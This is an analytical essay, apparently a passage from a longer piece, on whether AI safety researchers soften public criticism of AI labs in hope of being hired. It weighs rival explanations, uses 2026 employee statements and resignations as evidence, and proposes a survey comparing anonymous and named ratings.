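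Alignment nonprofits could be affected more than a large agency because so few people are qualified. Brundage and colleagues accept that this shortage might make a long wait impractical. They suggest that someone who has recently left a lab could work on an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, but not lead it. They want auditors to justify any such exception and disclose it prominently.

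Kempf prefers a narrow rule to a broad ban. If analysts couldn't join the banks they had recently rated but could join others, they would still have a reason to do accurate work. In *Leave the Door Open?*, Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026) likewise object to treating the revolving door as a single practice and argue for rules that depend on the context.

In AI, the narrow rule could easily turn into the broad one, because an evaluator who had worked on a report about four labs couldn't join any of them. An organisation could avoid this by assigning each person to one or two labs, but it would lose people who can compare them all. It could also ask staff to step back from work on a lab as soon as they apply there, much as Apollo Research already does with people who have a financial interest in a company. This would cause little disruption and wouldn't stop anyone from changing jobs, but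 it wouldn't cover the year an evaluator might spend thinking about applying.

All of these rules also depend on there being an evaluation. An independent researcher who decides not to write about a lab has no report in which to disclose anything.

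## Other explanations for mild criticism, and how to tell them apart

A researcher can criticize a lab mildly for reasons unrelated to getting a job there. She may think the lab is doing roughly the right thing, or prefer to complain to its staff privately. She may want to avoid criticizing her friends. Her opinion may also have moved closer to the lab's without her noticing. Readers see only what she publishes, so all of these look much like fear of a hiring penalty.

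### Honest agreement

Many people in AI safety accept the argument that somebody is going to build very powerful AI, so it is better if careful companies get there first. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton, who left Anthropic for METR in August, describes the dilemma this creates for lab staff. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, but if they carry on, they may take part in enormous harm. An outsider who accepts the argument will compare each lab with its rivals rather than with an ideal company, and will find less to condemn.

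A researcher can sincerely criticize a lab mildly without admiring it. In an online discussion of how the labs compare, one commenter guessed that if an average AI company does 100 units of harm for every dollar it spends, Anthropic does 75. The commenter thought Anthropic made things worse overall by adding to competition, but that a superintelligence under its control was a bit less likely to kill everyone. Someone with these views could sincerely write harshly about the industry and more gently about Anthropic.

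Opinions that people held before they could gain from them are more likely to be sincere. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) points out that Dario Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in technology. In a 2017 podcast interview, he already hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate on safety. These dates are good evidence against the claim Alexander is answering, that the labs' warnings are a marketing trick. They are less useful here, because Amodei can't have believed that Anthropic should stay at the frontier before Anthropic existed.

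### Persuasion in private

A researcher may also keep quiet in public because she thinks she can achieve more in private. The best evidence for this comes from people inside the labs. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that top researchers have enormous leverage over their employers because they are so scarce. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers disliked. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, although a company spokesperson said its policies depended mainly on how fast its technology was advancing.

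But some of those researchers had criticised the political group openly, so this is a better argument for speaking up from inside a lab than for speaking privately. Most independent researchers also have much less leverage, because a lab that annoys a nonprofit doesn't lose anyone who builds its models.

Private disagreement can even help the lab. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, gives an example in his essay *What just happened?* (2026). Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher, was working at OpenAI when Amodei, then a colleague, pushed to build much larger language models. Ngo believes Christiano opposed this internally, but OpenAI built the models anyway. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from that period, and says people took Christiano's thoughtfulness as a point in favour of OpenAI's whole strategy. If Ngo is right, outsiders took Christiano's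 silence as support for a strategy he partly opposed.

Preferring private talks is also convenient for anyone who wants a lab job, because it lets her feel she has done her duty without risking her chances of being hired. She may sincerely believe that private criticism works better and still believe it more readily than the evidence warrants.

### Friends at the labs

Safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area often have close friends at the labs, whatever their own career plans. One participant in an online discussion thought that awkwardness, more than money or glory, kept Anthropic's leaders from closing their most dangerous projects, because they would have to tell people very close to them to abandon something they had worked hard on. An outsider whose flatmate works on one of those projects faces a milder form of this awkwardness when criticizing it.

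If a researcher believes a criticism but withholds it because she dreads an argument, she is censoring herself. But her hope of a job isn't the reason, so a cooling-off period wouldn't make her more candid.

Ngo thinks the community gave Amodei and especially Sam Altman the benefit of the doubt for years because it was extremely afraid of publicly criticising powerful people and had a strong habit of assuming good faith. When he reread an old post about the lack of criticism of AI companies, he discovered that he himself had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was scared that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI, and he is now horrified by how sycophantic he was.

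This is a rare first-hand account, though he is reconstructing his motive from memory. He feared for the community's relationship with OpenAI and doesn't mention wanting a job. His vote made someone else's criticism a little harder to find, but he didn't withhold any of his own. Voting this way has no downside for the voter and doesn't publicly reveal who did it.

### Sincere views that follow incentives

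One organiser in the AI safety community has argued that because more than half of the field's talent works at labs, the incentives labs face largely shape the field's sense of how hard alignment is and whether the world is on track to build superintelligence safely.

That is an estimate of talent rather than a count of people, so it depends on how much weight each person gets. If labs employed 30 of every 100 safety researchers, and each of those 30 counted as three people, the labs would have 90 of 160 units of talent, or 56%. Nobody can check such weights. But the argument could hold even if the labs' share were smaller, because junior researchers learn from senior ones which problems look solvable. Someone who has never thought of applying to a lab could therefore pick up a lab's view of the subject.

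The organiser thought the world might be better off if established academic fields had taken up the problem separately, with worse tools but more independence. Another possibility was to give AI safety its own institutions, such as journals or formal membership, so that researchers could revise the field's positions deliberately. One person complained in reply that these ideas were too vague to act on.

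Ngo is more specific about how a sincere person's view might shift. The future could go so many ways that a researcher can nearly always find one in which her work helps. If she has a reason to want to believe that her work helps, she will tend to dwell on those futures.

His main example is the "overhang" argument. If computer chips pile up while AI methods lag behind, a later breakthrough could make AI improve dangerously fast, so some people argued for making progress now so that later progress would be slower. Ngo says people applied this argument to whichever part of AI development they wanted to speed up, and assumed that some other bottleneck would limit the damage. He also remembers hearing that WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a model browse the internet, would help safety because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment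 joined the project, which became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

Ngo admits it is hard to know why any particular person accepted these arguments. Some may have accepted them because they seemed correct. He also mentions motives that have little to do with money, such as the wish to have an impact or the fear of wasting one's potential.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for helping to invent deep learning, writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that he played down his colleagues' warnings for years and believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. According to Alexander, Bengio had no affiliation with a major AI company, so a researcher can evidently reason this way without the prospect of a lab's salary.

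His admission supports a reply in the comments on Joe Rogero's essay against taking lab jobs. One commenter had argued that people have a non-technical reason to believe that ordinary machine learning work will solve alignment, since the belief lets them take enjoyable, well-paid, prestigious jobs at AI companies without feeling guilty. Another commenter called this selective cynicism, because cynics make a similar argument about theorists outside the labs, though he found neither argument convincing. In that version, mainstream machine learning is hard and competitive, so believing in theoretical alignment work gets the theorists a pleasant research job at a nonprofit.

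He is right that a motive for holding a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. The harshest critics could be suspected of bias too, since their donors and supporters may expect them to be harsh. But the two biases won't cancel out unless they are about equally strong and common, and a nonprofit theorist's salary is a much smaller temptation than shares in Anthropic.

Some evidence counts against the idea that lab incentives have made people complacent about the danger itself. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives a similar figure for the next decade alone. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan,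 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Two employees are too few to generalize from, and Marks gave no figures. Incentives could also change what a researcher thinks a company should do about AI without changing how much she fears it.

### What lab employees say in public

Lab employees have more to lose by criticising a lab than outsiders who may never get an offer. If employees can attack their own labs and keep their jobs, outsiders' fear of a hiring penalty looks exaggerated. Two events in 2026 seem to show that employees can speak very freely.

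The first was Pacing the Frontier, a public statement published on 28 July. Its signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the signatory list made that day has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of each company's staff who had signed by that evening.

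| Employer | Signatories | Of whom anonymous | Estimated share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 (24%) | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 (18%) | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 67 (35%) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 (18%) | No estimate |

Trask's figure for Google is probably too high, because he seems to have divided the number of signatories from all of Google by the number of staff at Google DeepMind alone.

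Signing did little to defy the labs, since Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Most of the signatories' comments were about the risks of AI or the need for coordination in general, and only some blamed competition between companies or countries. Swante Scholz of Google was unusual in writing, under his own name, that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

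Nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names from a statement that their bosses supported. Fear of the chief executive can't easily explain this at Anthropic. Anonymous signatories may have worried about a hostile manager, a visa, online harassment or a future employer, or they may value privacy. Google's share of anonymous signatories was about twice OpenAI's, and the difference of 17 or 18 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. Google's staff may feel less free to speak, but the list doesn't include signatories' reasons for anonymity.

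The second event was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had signed the statement while at Anthropic. He announced it on 8 September, after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff hadn't taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it and raced anyway.

He gave up Anthropic shares as well as a salary. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, two months before any of those shares would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he was afraid the race would force it to. So he condemned the company's strategy without accusing it of specific misconduct.

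Coxon spoke as he left, so his case doesn't show what an employee can say and still keep their job. The reactions of people who stayed are more informative. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Hubinger and Marks publicly backed some of his claims, and that Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But these colleagues were mostly confirming dangers that Anthropic acknowledges. Marks wrote about AI developers in general and stressed that he was speaking only for himself.

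The clearest case of an employee criticising a specific decision is Joshua Achiam's public objection to OpenAI's subpoenas in 2025. He gave OpenAI as his employer when he signed Pacing the Frontier the following summer, so he hadn't lost his job over the criticism. He was senior, though, and Curi's account of researchers' leverage suggests that a lab would tolerate a lot from people it couldn't replace, which is protection a junior applicant doesn't have.

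Even staff may face limits on dissent. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi treats this as a sign of how much dissent the company will tolerate, but if the employees did leak secrets, most companies would have fired them whatever their opinions.

A week later Bengio called on people at frontier labs who truly prioritise safety to leave. He argued that their work wasn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He said he wasn't judging those who stayed and acknowledged that they had real reasons to. He has a stake in this because he runs LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safe AI and wants to hire such people. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

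Bengio quoted Coxon's description of his former colleagues, who had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was focus on making their own work as safe as possible. This view is another reason to stay silent that doesn't involve fear. If a researcher thinks nothing she says will change anything, then B, the value she places on speaking in the earlier model, is close to zero. She would keep quiet even if a lab promised never to hold criticism against her.

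### What each explanation predicts

The explanations imply different things about what a researcher would say anonymously, how her tone would change around a job application, and which labs she would criticize most mildly.

| Explanation | What she says anonymously | Around a job application | Differences by lab or city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a hiring penalty | Harsher than in public | Softer before she applies, harsher once she rules out a lab job | Mildest about the lab she hopes to join |
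| Honest agreement | Same as in public | No change | Depends on how each lab behaves |
| Private persuasion | Harsher than in public | No change | Mildest about labs where somebody listens to her |
| Friendship | Harsher than in public | No change, unless she also loses touch with her friends | Mildest about her friends' employers, and in the Bay Area |
| Views that shift sincerely | Same as in public | Softens gradually, in private as well | Milder wherever she meets many lab staff |

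A large gap between a researcher's anonymous and public opinions would count against the explanations that she honestly agrees with the labs or has sincerely changed her mind. Timing could then help to separate fear of hurting her job prospects from friendship with lab staff. If she becomes more critical after ruling out a lab job, fear is the more likely explanation, because she still has the same friends.

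There is little evidence yet on whether anonymous opinions differ from public ones. Hendrycks described such a difference when he claimed that groups privately agreed with the statement against Anthropic, but he didn't name the groups. Pacing the Frontier can't show a difference because its named and anonymous signatories endorsed the same words.

The evidence on timing consists of individual cases. Coxon and Benton both published their harshest criticism after deciding to leave Anthropic, as we would expect if fear had held them back. But a person who is becoming more critical is likely both to resign and to speak out. Benton says he had meant to write about his decision at some point, and that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more straight away. He also insisted that the problem wasn't one particular company, though he no longer worked for any lab.

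A researcher could adapt Lourie's method for studying share analysts to nonprofit staff who later joined a lab, by comparing their public posts about the lab in their last year outside it with their colleagues' posts about the same events. This would need few resources, but it would miss anything the staff chose not to post, and it couldn't show whether milder criticism came from fear or from growing admiration for the lab.

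Anthropic's staff signed Pacing the Frontier at about five times the rate of Google's. Anthropic may give its staff more freedom, or it may hire more people who are frightened of AI. There is no comparable figure for cities, because the list of signatories gives employers and job titles but not locations.

### A study that could separate them

The most useful study would compare what the same person says anonymously and under her own name. Suppose the organisers recruit 200 people from alignment nonprofits and training programmes, half of whom would like a job at Anthropic. Each person reads short factual files on two decisions Anthropic has made and scores each decision from 0 (reasonable) to 10 (seriously irresponsible). The organisers toss a coin to decide which score to publish with her name, and the other stays anonymous. She gives only numbers, so nobody can recognise her writing style.

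Let A be a group's average anonymous score and N its average named score. The softening that goes with wanting the job is

(A − N) for people who want it − (A − N) for people who don't

For example, people who want the job might average 6 anonymously and 4 under their own names, while the others average 8 and 7. The first group's drop is larger by (6 − 4) − (8 − 7) = 1 point. People who want the job also think better of Anthropic in private by 2 points, perhaps because admirers are more likely to apply (a selection effect) or because their views have drifted. The subtraction removes that private difference, so it isn't counted as fear.

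Asking each person for two scores also makes the result more precise. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and each person's two scores correlate at 0.6, the margin of error would be about half a point. With one score from each of the 200 people, it would be about 1.1 points, which is too wide to detect the effect in the example.

The organisers should ask participants in advance whether they have friends at Anthropic and whether they have raised concerns with its staff privately. They could then check whether the gap is more closely related to friendship or private contact than to job hopes. They could also repeat the exercise a year later. If some people had become keener on a lab job and their anonymous scores had fallen too, that would suggest a sincere change in their views.

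The organisers would have to actually publish the named scores, because participants wouldn't fear giving a score that future employers will never see. They would also have to warn participants that a harsh score might hurt their chances of a job. The warning would put off the people who are most afraid, so the study would underestimate the fear. But the organisers could ask everyone who refuses to be named for an anonymous score, and see whether those scores are harsher than the rest.
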